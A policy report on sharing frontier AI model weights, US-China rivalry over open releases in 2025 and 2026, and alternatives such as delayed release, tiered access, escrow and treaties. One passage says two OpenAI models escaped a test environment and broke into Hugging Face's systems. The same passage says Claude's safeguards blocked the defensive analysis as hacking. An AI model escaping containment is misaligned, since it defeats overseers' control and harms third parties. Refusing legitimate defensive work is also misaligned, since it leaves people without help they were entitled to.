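The plan would have released American atomic knowledge in stages. American officials would first reveal enough theory for other governments to judge the plan. The authority would receive more as it took on each task, and the design of the bomb would come last. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might shorten a well-equipped rival's five-year bomb programme by up to a year. The authority would have to bring uranium supplies under control before it went further. Some plants would stay on American soil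 throughout, in case the plan collapsed.

Publishing frontier weights would differ from the 1946 plan for sharing nuclear knowledge. A country that learned nuclear theory in 1946 still needed years to build a bomb, while an engineer with enough chips can run a downloaded model within days. The plan tied each disclosure to new safeguards, but a developer that publishes weights gets no inspections in return. The plan also offered a way to end the race by taking bomb-making out of national control, whereas a government that downloads a model can go on training a better one in secret.

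Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, because developers need them and governments can count and track them more easily than files. But private companies already own huge numbers of them in many countries, so an international authority would start much later than the one the consultants had in mind.

The plan also never showed whether openness would have slowed the nuclear race. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that it depended on cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union. The American government presented a revised version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations. According to *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a LessWrong post, the Soviets objected to accepting intrusive inspections in return for a promise that the United States would eventually give up its bombs. The two sides were still arguing when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

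### What decides the direction

A release can speed a race only if it gives a rival something the rival would not soon have had anyway. Most open-weight releases in 2026 came from labs behind the frontier, and the closed leaders had little to learn from them. These releases mainly helped other followers, so they probably narrowed the leaders' lead somewhat without changing who was ahead. An American lab that published its best model would have a much larger effect.

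Losing a lead is harmful only if the leader would have used it well. Bostrom's argument assumes a developer that would pause or accept a slower, safer system if it had enough time. If the leader would use a longer lead to move further ahead, a release takes away little safety and may prevent a monopoly. Governments can't easily tell in advance which kind of leader they have. A developer could give them better evidence by committing to specific safety work and letting outsiders check it.

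Whether a release slows a rival depends on why the rival is racing. A government that mainly fears exclusion might slow down once it had good models of its own, particularly if it expected to get later ones too, but one that wants to dominate others would take the weights and keep racing. The United States and China probably each have both motives, and there is no direct evidence that a release has led either to slow its frontier research.

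The effect of open release also depends on the stage of AI development. While models are still far from giving any state a decisive advantage, a lead of a few months adds little safety, and sharing may build some trust while giving up little. Close to that point, those months might be the only time available to test a dangerous system. Releasing the leader's best weights would then be more likely to make the race worse, unless the leader had also convinced its rivals that they would share in whatever came next.

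## How the United States, China and other countries responded to open releases in 2025 and 2026

Four releases allow a rough check of the claim that open weights ease rivalry: DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss in August 2025, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026. Companies released all four for commercial or strategic reasons, and nobody offered any in return for restraint. They are therefore better evidence of how governments react to a competitor's free model than of what a negotiated gift might achieve.

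### DeepSeek R1 and the "Sputnik moment"

DeepSeek's R1 shocked investors because it was good and cheap. According to Stanford HAI, Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss in market value of any company in US stock market history. This was probably because investors feared that AI developers would need fewer Nvidia chips.

Anyone could download R1 and adapt it for free, but much of the American debate was about the US losing its lead. The investor Marc Andreessen called the model "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957 that started the space race. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* reports that some people also took R1 as evidence that US chip export controls were futile or even counterproductive. These reactions were mostly to the model's quality and price, so a closed model with the same abilities might have caused much of the same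 alarm.

Chinese developers then made their models easier to adopt by releasing their 2025 flagships under the permissive Apache 2.0 and MIT licences. Some of their earlier licences had restricted commercial use. Stanford researchers cited in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* see the change as a deliberate strategy to speed up adoption abroad. Moonshot partly reversed the trend in 2026 by releasing Kimi K3 under a stricter licence.

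### OpenAI's "democratic rails"

OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August 2025. Its announcement, *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), presented the release as a way to spread AI's benefits to nonprofits, smaller organisations and emerging markets. OpenAI also argued that free models would help build the next generation of AI infrastructure on "democratic rails" and give "swing states" an incentive to choose democratic over autocratic AI. It called AI models "a form of soft power" and said that the country with the most widely adopted models shapes the standards others follow.

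OpenAI planned to offer the models to governments through OpenAI for Countries, its programme for helping US allies and partners build AI infrastructure. It also tied the release to the White House's AI Action Plan, which had endorsed open-weight models as a way to support American leadership.

OpenAI's stated aim in releasing gpt-oss was to win over countries not firmly aligned with either the United States or China. The release was not meant to reassure China. Chinese developers could download gpt-oss like everyone else, but OpenAI kept its strongest models closed. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, so gpt-oss gave Chinese labs little they could not soon have had anyway.

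### GLM-5.2 and the shutdown of Fable 5

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June 2026, the day after a US government order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 worldwide. The Chinese company's founder publicly lamented the "sudden restriction of certain frontier models". *Model Panic*, an article from R Street, a Washington think tank that opposes restrictions on open models, argues that the order helped Chinese developers and showed the world that Washington had a "kill switch" for American AI. It predicts that developers in Jakarta, São Paulo or Nairobi will use whatever is available and won't commit to a technology that an official can turn off.

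The timing made GLM-5.2 more attractive than its test scores alone would have. A foreign company that lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could download GLM-5.2 as a replacement the next day, although AISI found in its tests that the model was months behind the best closed models at cyber tasks.

An American company also benefited from a Chinese open release. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face staff first asked Anthropic's Claude models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards classified much of the work as hacking and blocked it. Hugging Face then used a version of GLM-5.2 that Nvidia had compressed, according to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026). GLM-5.2's Chinese developer had no part in that decision and could not have prevented it.

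### Kimi K3 and the new organisation in Shanghai

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, just before the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. At the conference, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The members include Indonesia, Brazil, Malaysia, South Africa, Senegal, Russia and Pakistan, and a Chinese official said privately that Beijing wants many more, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026).

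China's President Xi Jinping promised to help the Global South close the "AI and digital divides" and to prevent "new historical injustice in AI". China also plans about 5,000 training places through centres linked to groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. These places may help countries that lack engineers more than another free model would.

Cheung and Wang compare WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China created a decade earlier. In both international organisations, China supplies the main resource before anyone else proposes an alternative. The bank had to approve and finance each project, whereas countries already had the models when WAICO began.

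This also limits what China can ask for. A government can download K3 without joining WAICO or voting with China, so membership has to offer something else, such as training, computing power or easier access to technology that isn't public.

Some Chinese academics describe open-weight models as a "digital public good". The law professor Zhang Huibin expects recipients to accept the standards that come with the models. He calls this "using technology to carry rules" and considers it more persuasive than exporting rules alone. OpenAI had made much the same argument for American models a year earlier.

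Neither the United States nor China has shown that releasing open models spreads its rules or values. A programmer in Nairobi who downloads Qwen under Apache 2.0 does not have to follow Chinese rules on how to use it, and someone who builds on gpt-oss does not have to support democracy. The models may still give each country influence indirectly. Chatham House argues that China's bid to lead on AI rules would gain little support without models that people want to use, which is plausible because governments have more reason to listen to a country whose technology they depend on.

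### Washington's response to Kimi K3

On 22 July, US officials accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of sanctions, and the Commerce Department was investigating whether companies such as Moonshot had obtained American chips illegally, according to *As AI grows more powerful, a U.S.-China feud threatens safety efforts* (Reuters, via BNN Bloomberg, 2026). A White House official said that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, *White House*, 2026).

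Moonshot published K3's weights anyway on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. Sanctions could still punish the company after that, but they could not undo the release.

"Open source is not open season on American IP," Bessent said. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, officials discussed several measures besides blacklisting Chinese labs and making American hosts liable for security breaches: a national emergency order against transactions involving Chinese models, warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators, disclosure requirements, and pressure through congressional hearings.

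#### The industry's objections

Many American companies opposed restrictions on Chinese open-weight models because they use these models or sell services that run them. Just Security reports that 179 AI companies urged officials not to impose restrictions, and that OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined them. All four also signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter dated 24 July.

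The Microsoft letter defends open weights in general and does not mention China. The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, increase competition and keep customers from being locked into one supplier. They acknowledge the loss of control but argue against a prohibition, because defenders need tools as good as the attackers'. They call distillation a widely used technique and want the government to address unlawful extraction from closed models with targeted rules.

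Anthropic did not sign. It opposed a blanket ban on open-weight models but wanted policies against distillation by companies based in "an authoritarian state seeking to overtake the US at the frontier". Everyone involved had money at stake. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with K3, Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models, and many of the smaller signatories would pay more for AI if they lost access to Chinese weights.

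Brookings adds that a ban would invite retaliation and reduce American companies' incentive to innovate. It compares AI models with electric cars. High US tariffs kept Chinese cars out of the American market, but Chinese manufacturers still came to dominate other markets.

### The distillation dispute

The accusation about Fable 5 was weak. The model was available from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July, so Moonshot could have used it for at most 18 days before announcing K3. Moonshot denied distilling K3 from other companies' models. Lambert concluded that Fable 5 "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher".

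China's Ministry of Commerce first responded directly to the distillation accusations in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. It said the accusations lacked any evidence and amounted to a double standard, since many US companies had themselves distilled Chinese models. The ministry promised to take "all measures necessary" against any action that substantially harmed Chinese interests, but it also asked the United States for more dialogue on AI.

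On 8 September three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made a broader accusation in a joint advisory. They allege that since at least late 2024 DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, using intermediaries to get around the providers' restrictions. The agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate, but they describe these campaigns as the core of the companies' strategy and say the Chinese government was probably aware of them.

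The short life of Fable 5 does not refute this version, because this version covers nearly two years and many models. Some support for it came from the Chinese side in November. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month but delayed it. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that one person familiar with the matter told Reuters the delay was partly due to American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. If that is right, Z.ai had been relying on the outputs of American models. However, the claim comes from one anonymous source, and it does not show how much of any released model came from distillation.

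The dispute affects how the US government sees Chinese releases. An official who believes Moonshot copied K3 from an American model sees its release as giving away something that belonged to someone else, though a defender of open weights may regard it as a gift to the world.

### What the United States adopted

By October most of the July proposals had produced no results. Zhou found that the government had not even adopted a comprehensive policy against distillation.

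| Measure | What happened |
|---|---|
| Putting Chinese labs on the Entity List over distillation | Discussed in July; not done by mid-October |
| Emergency order against transactions with Chinese models | Discussed |
| Liability for American companies that host Chinese models | Considered |
| Ban on Chinese models in federal agencies and the military | Proposed in Congress; not law in mid-October |
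| Formal accusation against six Chinese companies | Published on 8 September |
| Licences for Chinese companies' large-scale use of US chips abroad | In force since 19 November |

Companies acted faster than the government. In October, Anthropic said that new defences had cut by 90% to 99% the amount of reasoning outsiders could extract from Claude. It had also banned tens of thousands of accounts. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, suggested that such defences could reduce the need for government action on open models.

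The chip rule and Anthropic's defences both make it harder to build the next Chinese model, but neither affects weights that are already public. People familiar with Moonshot's plans told Reuters that the usual six months between its major releases could stretch to 12 months or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. A country that relied only on those releases would then fall about six months further behind before each new one.

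Z.ai has partly worked around the problem. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large.

American companies also responded with open models. Reflection AI, a startup in which Nvidia has invested about $800 million, released its first open-weight model, Beam, in early October. Amazon followed with Ergo in December. Developers in other countries gained from this competition because they had more models to choose from and did not have to promise anything to the US or Chinese government.

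### How much other countries use Chinese models

The best-known estimate of Chinese models' popularity comes from *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND that analysed visits from 135 countries to the websites of large language models. Chinese models' share of visits rose from 3% to 13% in the two months after DeepSeek released R1.

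Visits to American sites kept growing over the same period, so DeepSeek seems mostly to have attracted additional use. The surge had eased by August 2025, when American sites had about 93% of visits and Chinese sites had at most 7%. But total visits had more than tripled since April 2024, to nearly 8.2 billion a month, so even a smaller share meant many more users than before R1.

Chinese models had their highest shares of visits in developing countries and in countries with close ties to China. Their share passed 10% in 30 countries and 20% in 11. Wang and Siler-Evans doubt that Chinese diplomacy had much influence on ordinary users. Chinese models cost a sixth to a quarter as much as American ones, but price may not have mattered much to these users either, because most people use free versions.

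These figures are a poor measure of open-weight use, because visitors to DeepSeek's website use a hosted service that DeepSeek can withdraw. Conversable Economist's *US China Competition for AI Markets* (2026) points out that web traffic misses organisations that download a model and run it. Measures that come closer to capturing that kind of use give Chinese models a much larger share.

| Measure | Chinese share | What it misses |
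|---|---|---|
| Visits to model websites, early 2025 | 13% | Models that people run themselves |
| Visits to model websites, August 2025 | At most 7% | Models that people run themselves |
| Use through OpenRouter, 2025 | Up to nearly 30% | Customers who buy directly from a developer |
| Model downloads from Hugging Face, by 2026 | 41% | Whether anyone uses the model after downloading it |

The OpenRouter figure counts only Chinese open models, whose share was 1.2% in late 2024. It also covers only requests that pass through OpenRouter's marketplace, though ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* presents it as a share of worldwide use. OpenRouter's customers are largely software developers who compare prices and can switch models easily, so cheap open models should do unusually well there.

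The download figure comes from Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, two AI governance researchers writing in The Wire China. Chatham House cites a report that Alibaba's Qwen models alone have had nearly a billion downloads. But one company may download the same model many times, and a download for a student's brief experiment counts the same as one for a ministry's new service.

Governments have relied on Chinese models less than the download figures might suggest. The national language-model projects in CNAS's January 2026 data used Llama far more often than Qwen. These projects take months to build, so the choice may reflect which model was best a year or more earlier.

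Together, the measures suggest that most people still use American chatbots, while many developers who want a model of their own choose a Chinese one. China has gained influence by offering good models at low prices, but another country's developers could reduce that influence by offering better ones.

### Open-weight safety as common ground

Loke and Casper, writing after Trump and Xi's May 2026 summit in Beijing, see open-weight models as an unusually promising subject for cooperation between the United States and China. US media had reported that the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups was one of three AI topics on the summit's agenda.

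They begin by arguing that a government checking a rival's closed model has to trust the developer or negotiate special access, but researchers anywhere can download an open-weight model and test it. America's CAISI has already tested Chinese models, and a think tank linked to the Chinese government has examined 15 leading open coding models for misuse and other risks.

The two countries both want open models for economic reasons, and both would suffer if criminals used one to cause a disaster. Loke and Casper warn that a "Chernobyl Moment" could turn the public in both countries against open models altogether. They propose starting with a working group of technical and policy experts, which might later agree on shared standards for high-risk models and on capabilities that no developer should release.

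Anyone can inspect a model once its weights are published, but by then it can't be recalled. Testing before release would be more useful, but the developer would have to show its unpublished weights to a foreign or international tester, which requires some of the trust that open weights were supposed to make unnecessary.

Tests after release could still help enforce a promise about later models. Suppose both countries agreed that their developers would leave specialised information about dangerous pathogens out of training data. Each could test the other's published models for that knowledge, and a developer that ignored the rule would risk being caught.

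Just Security proposes a stricter rule that would require all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to pass safety tests before entering the US market. China could hardly object in principle, because it already makes developers submit models for screening before offering them to the Chinese public. Ideally, a neutral international agency would do the testing for all governments. The rule would be easier to apply to companies that sell a model than to people who download it.

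Loke and Casper acknowledge that either government might use safety standards against the other's companies. The July 2026 proposals to ban Chinese models show why this worry is serious. American officials raised security concerns about foreign open models while promoting domestic ones, which also lose their safeguards when users modify them.

### Rivalry between the leaders, and relations with everyone else

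The US government did not become noticeably less competitive after any of the Chinese releases. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Bessent still argued that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. According to BNN Bloomberg, China considered limiting foreign access to its models in retaliation for American threats. Its draft export controls in October were milder, but they would let officials stop later releases.

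The two governments nevertheless cooperated more on AI. In July they were planning their first AI talks under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Analysts warned that the dispute over K3 could prevent both the talks and Xi's visit to Washington. The visit went ahead less than three weeks after the security agencies' accusation. The governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, although CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

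Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

The open releases did not prevent cooperation, but no available account credits them with either agreement. Trade was probably more important. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Lutnick may have held back chip restrictions to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

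It is hard to tell how much of the hostility was a reaction to openness and how much to competition. Officials' main charges against K3 were about how Moonshot had built it, and they made them five days before the weights came out. They might have made the same charges against an equally strong closed model. But Moonshot had already promised to publish the weights, so officials knew that American companies would soon be able to use K3 without paying Moonshot.

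Openness had a clearer effect on who defended the Chinese labs. American companies that hosted Chinese weights or built products on them had their own reasons to oppose a ban. Because many Americans distrust Chinese companies' APIs, a closed K3 would probably have had fewer American users to defend it. Publishing the weights seems to have divided the United States over how to respond without making its government less wary.

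In its strongest version, the case for sharing is that a country that is behind will feel safer, and hurry less, if the leader gives it good models. This has hardly been tested. Three of the four releases went from Chinese companies that were behind to an American industry that was ahead. The fourth, gpt-oss, came from OpenAI, a leading American lab, but it was not OpenAI's best model, and the company promoted it as a way to outcompete China. An American release of frontier weights, with a credible promise of more, might affect Beijing differently.

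Countries outside the US-China rivalry gained more clearly. They had a free alternative when Fable 5 went offline, and many could use American and Chinese models side by side. But they were exposed to measures that the two powers aimed at each other. Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, all founding members of WAICO, are among the countries that now need US licences for advanced chips. The stated reason is the risk that chips sent there will end up in China, and nothing suggests that the United States was punishing them for joining WAICO.

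## Ways to share that keep some control or give some permanence

A developer has options between publishing its best model at launch and keeping it on its own servers for good. It can publish the weights later, publish only its less dangerous models, or give copies to a few governments. Leading countries could also promise access by treaty, or offer other countries shares and votes instead of weights.

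### Publishing each model after a delay

A developer can sell hosted access to a new model first and publish the weights months later. OpenAI did something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, publishing smaller versions first and the largest one 264 days after announcing it, according to Commey. Moonshot waited only 11 days with Kimi K3. Elon Musk's xAI tends to publish an old model once a newer one is running reliably, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). That rule is harder for outsiders to plan around than a date, because xAI decides when the newer model is ready.

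Suppose a leading American lab launches a new model every three months and promises to publish each one six months after its first deployment. The newest published model would be six months behind the frontier on the day it came out, and nine months behind just before the next one replaced it.

The best open-weight models of 2026 have been about four months behind the frontier on average. A one-month delay would beat that by about a month and a half. A three-month delay would mainly help governments that refuse to use Chinese models, since the best American open-weight model was about six months behind in early December. A delay of six months or more would give foreign developers little benefit as long as other labs kept publishing at their current pace.

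Even a promise to publish weights after a 12-month delay could be useful as insurance. If every other developer stopped publishing weights, it would keep foreign users' lag between 12 and 15 months.

A delay also gives other people time to prepare. Commey models a "defender-first window", in which selected defenders, such as the maintainers of important software, get the model at launch. They gain a head start only if they finish their repairs before the weights come out and before skilled attackers get a similar model some other way. If defenders finish at a rate of μ per year and attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ per year, a window of τ years works with probability:

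μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In Commey's illustrative base case, defenders need about five months on average and attackers need about 13. The last column below assumes that attackers need only three months.

| Delay | Lag of the newest published model | Chance defenders finish first, slow attackers | Chance defenders finish first, fast attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 to 4 months | 18% | 16% |
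| 3 months | 3 to 6 months | 42% | 31% |
| 6 months | 6 to 9 months | 60% | 37% |
| 12 months | 12 to 15 months | 70% | 38% |

Waiting 12 months instead of six raises the chance of success against fast attackers by only about one percentage point. If defenders need two years on average, a one-year window works just 11% of the time. A long delay would still hold back amateurs, who can't easily find a substitute.

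Commey recommends tying the window to finished work, such as tested patches. But a developer allowed to wait for patches can keep extending the window, so recipients would want a final date too.

Commey also compared release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 44% of them, a defender-first window in 31% and permanent hosting in 18%. These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose, so they don't show how often each policy would be best in practice.

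Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* says that developers of closed models could use a six-month lead to warn people of a danger. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) objects that keeping the best models behind paywalls because of speculative risks could create "digital feudalism". It notes that OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because the model trailed closed ones, including GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later.

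#### How a developer could break the promise

In August 2025, Musk published the weights of Grok 2.5 and promised to release those of Grok 3 in about six months (Alomar, 2025, *Grok 3 will be out in six months, says Elon Musk*). He confirmed the plan in February 2026, when the release was due. The weights had still not been released a year after the promise, according to *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, a summary of a Reddit discussion. That is a weak source, but Epoch AI's undated page *Grok 3* also lists the model as closed.

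xAI released the weights of Grok 2.5 under a custom licence that limits commercial products built on the model, according to Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5, But License Restrictions Spark Debate*.

A formal promise could fail in several other ways:

- The developer could use its best model only internally, so that the countdown from first deployment never started.
- It could publish a smaller or weaker version under the same name.
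- It could declare the model too dangerous to publish. This might be true, but outsiders would have to take its word.
- Its government could forbid the release.

A contract could close some of these gaps. It could start the countdown at the first use outside the research team, specify the licence and let an independent evaluator decide whether a danger justified more delay. To deal with government orders, the developer would need to get export permission in advance, though a later administration might still withdraw it.

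Companies have an uneven record on voluntary promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on their commitments to the US government, and they averaged 22.9% on securing model weights and 34.4% on helping outsiders report problems. The first score may be too harsh, because describing security measures in detail can weaken them.

### Releasing models according to what they can do

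*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argued that some future models would be too risky to publish at first, but might become safe to publish as society grew more resilient. In the meantime, developers could widen access in stages and give researchers and auditors special access.

Toh and Jain propose three tiers of access. Anyone could download models made for learning. Researchers and businesses would register to use stronger ones, either as controlled downloads or on the provider's servers. Only vetted organisations could use frontier models, and only through hosted access. Each model would go into the highest tier that any of these factors indicates: its abilities, its autonomy, the harm it could do in its field, or its purpose and safety record. A company therefore couldn't get a frontier model into the lowest tier by calling it a tutor.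 Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to assign the tiers.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, suggest letting vetted researchers download the riskier models, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to volunteers' health data. Other researchers could experiment in a sandbox that prevents them from copying the weights. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that developers would have to pay for staff and monitoring, and that as models improve, most of the world might lose access to the best ones.

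Weights shared through a controlled download can leak. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone posted them online about a week later. A sandbox reduces this risk, but the developer can close it at any time, so foreign users' access is no more secure than it is with ordinary hosting.

Tiers also do little if other developers ignore them. Özcan and colleagues point out that in 2025 Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as a possible weapons risk. DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks didn't test for the same dangers, so R1 may still have been less risky. Developers have tried staged releases and controlled downloads, but no independent body yet assigns all companies' models to tiers.

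### Narrow models

A country could instead share narrow models, which are built for one job, such as reading medical scans or predicting floods. *Sharing the AI Windfall* favours such models partly because they are easier to test than general ones. Justen also suggests that the United States could give rivals narrow defensive models if they credibly committed to stop certain high-risk AI development and not to steal American weights. Sharing narrow models would also fit the approach in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), which combines technology transfer with limits on the spread of dangerous abilities.

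Many narrow models already exist, including the one that diagnoses cassava disease on farmers' phones, and they need little hardware.

It is harder to build a useful cyber-defence model that attackers can't use. A model that finds flaws in a hospital's software can find the same flaws for a criminal. Moonshot ran into a similar problem when it tried to remove hacking skills from K3.1 Pro.

In biology, a narrow tool may be safer to share than a general model for now. Özcan and colleagues cite a National Academies report that found specialised biological design tools could not yet produce a pandemic pathogen on their own, while a RAND report warned that general language models were rapidly approaching expert performance. But a narrow tool, such as a free crop model, would do little to reassure a government that fears exclusion from frontier AI.

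### Weights for selected governments

A leading state could give frontier weights to a few governments under an agreement. The agreement might require recipients to keep the weights in guarded data centres, record how they use them and admit inspectors. Unlike a public release, a private transfer lets the giver leave out governments that don't comply.

The giver can't reliably take back a model it has handed over, because no inspector could prove that a government had deleted every copy. Each new recipient also gives spies another place to steal the weights from.

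Özcan and colleagues mention an early method called Deep-Lock, which might encrypt a model's parameters so that only people with a key could modify it. If it worked, recipients could run the model but not remove its safeguards. But the method is unproven, and recipients that could not modify the model would gain less independence.

No government is publicly known to have given another government the weights of a frontier model in this way. China's draft export rules would let Beijing approve such transfers by licence. A recipient would still need its own data centre and engineers, so the option suits Japan or Germany better than Senegal.

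### Weights held by a third party

In an escrow arrangement, an independent party holds something valuable and hands it over if an agreed event happens. A developer could deposit an encrypted copy of each model and keep selling hosted access. If the developer or its government broke the agreement by cutting off a customer, the independent party would give that customer the weights.

The trigger for releasing the weights would be hard to set. The June 2026 order stopped access to Fable 5 for 18 days. If the agreement released the weights after 30 days without access, customers would have received nothing. If it released them after three days, the US government would have permanently lost control of a frontier model over a dispute it settled within weeks.

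The third party would also need protection from pressure. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) suggests encrypting a model's weights and dividing them among the founding members of an international project. At least two-thirds of the members would have to agree to unlock them. Forethought suggests nine member countries, so any six could unlock the weights and any four could block it. Forethought intends this to stop the United States from seizing a shared project, but a similar arrangement could protect a foreign customer.

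Encryption protects the weights only while they are stored. A computer must decrypt them to run the model, so whoever controls that computer may be able to copy them. The members would also have to check that the developer had deposited the real model and not a weaker one.

Patell and Guest examine escrow for money and computer chips. A country could wait until it got its deposit back and then break its promise, so they suggest keeping chips abroad indefinitely. The owner would use them remotely, and the host country could seize them after a breach. But a deposit that is large today might mean little to a country that powerful AI had made much richer. Deposited weights lose value even sooner because newer models replace them, so the developer would have to keep adding to the deposit.

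Escrow for frontier model weights is still only a proposal. It would also do little for a country without chips, which would receive weights it couldn't run just as it lost its hosted service.

### Hosted access guaranteed by treaty

A treaty could make hosted access more dependable without giving anyone the weights. It could require several months' notice before a cut-off, so that hospitals and ministries had time to switch, and let an arbitrator award compensation if the provider's government broke its terms. Recipients would need little more than an internet connection, and the provider could still block misuse.

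Governments have discussed a less firm version of this. Days after Fable 5 went offline in June 2026, G7 leaders talked about giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, according to diplomats quoted by The Jerusalem Post. The later arrangements left the decision with Washington. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that Anthropic's partner programme was to give 150 more organisations in over 15 countries access to Mythos, but the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw it.

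A promise of access would have to specify which model partners receive. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) expects that different countries could get different versions of the same American systems, so a provider could honour a vague promise with a weaker model. Partners might also get new models late. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points to a June 2026 executive order that provides for a voluntary preview of some models for the US government before any partner sees them. A classified threshold determines which models the order covers. RUSI worries that decisions about access are quietly moving out of open politics.

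Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warns that siding with one superpower doesn't guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, accepts that most middle powers will have to import frontier AI and advises them to make deals with several suppliers while maintaining their own, less capable models. This approach doesn't depend on anyone honouring a treaty, but a single order from the US government could still cut off a country whose suppliers are all American.

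### Shares and joint projects

Other countries could also own part of the companies that build frontier AI. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that these companies sell shares around the world, including to rival governments. A single country might own up to 20%. Bostrom hopes that rivals with a stake in the leading company's success would be less eager to race against it.

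Foreign owners might have little say in the company. In one version, ordinary shares carry one vote each and founders' shares carry 1,000, so a government with a million ordinary shares would have as many votes as someone with 1,000 founders' shares. The home government could still regulate the company or block its products.

The main danger is that the home government seizes the company or forces foreigners to sell their shares. Bostrom suggests legal protections and putting data centres in several countries, which could seize them in response. He argues that governments are more likely to respect established property rights than new rules written for AI.

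Poor countries could afford few shares. Bostrom compares the options using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to 1, when one person owns everything. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide, and 0.96 for an AI project that belonged equally to all Americans and to nobody else. Both are extremely unequal, though shares are slightly less so. People can already buy shares in some AI developers, but without the special protections for foreign owners that this proposal includes.

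Countries could develop models jointly. Uppsala University (2026) describes a partnership of democracies that would guarantee its members access to its models and a say in how it trained and controlled them. Sweden could contribute low-carbon electricity and researchers, while other members supplied computers or data. The partnership might put reliability for government work ahead of speed, though Uppsala University cautions that the partnership wouldn't automatically be safer.

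Forethought's more ambitious plan is for an organisation that would build AI able to do nearly all human work. Its model is Intelsat, through which governments jointly ran communications satellites. Members would stop frontier training elsewhere. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could decide most matters alone, but publishing weights would need a two-thirds majority and support from two-thirds of the founding members. All the founders could shut down the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States.

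Countries that stayed outside the project and agreed not to train frontier models would get cheap, restricted API access and share 10% of the equity. Half of that equity would be split equally among them and half by population. If about 190 countries qualified, Kenya would own roughly 0.06% of the project, below the 1% stake needed for a seat on its board. Kenya would share in the profits, but others would still control its access to the models.

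Forethought expects a joint project to reduce racing and to keep any one country from controlling the technology. It also lists reasons for doubt, including bureaucracy, more opportunities for spies and too much power in one organisation. As of 2025, Bostrom knew of no frontier AI project run by an international organisation.

### How the options compare

| Option | Who can withdraw it | Can it exclude those who don't comply? | Can the giver monitor use? | What hardware does the recipient need? | Do improvements follow? |
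|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public release at launch | Nobody | No | No | Chips or a hosting company | Only if the developer keeps publishing |
| Public release after a delay | Developer or its government, until publication | Only before publication | Only before publication | Chips or a hosting company | Yes, late, if the promise holds |
| Release by capability | Provider, for hosted models | Yes, in the upper tiers | Yes, for hosted models | From an internet connection to a data centre | Only in tiers the user can enter |
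| Narrow open models | Nobody | No | No | Often a phone or one server | Only if someone updates them |
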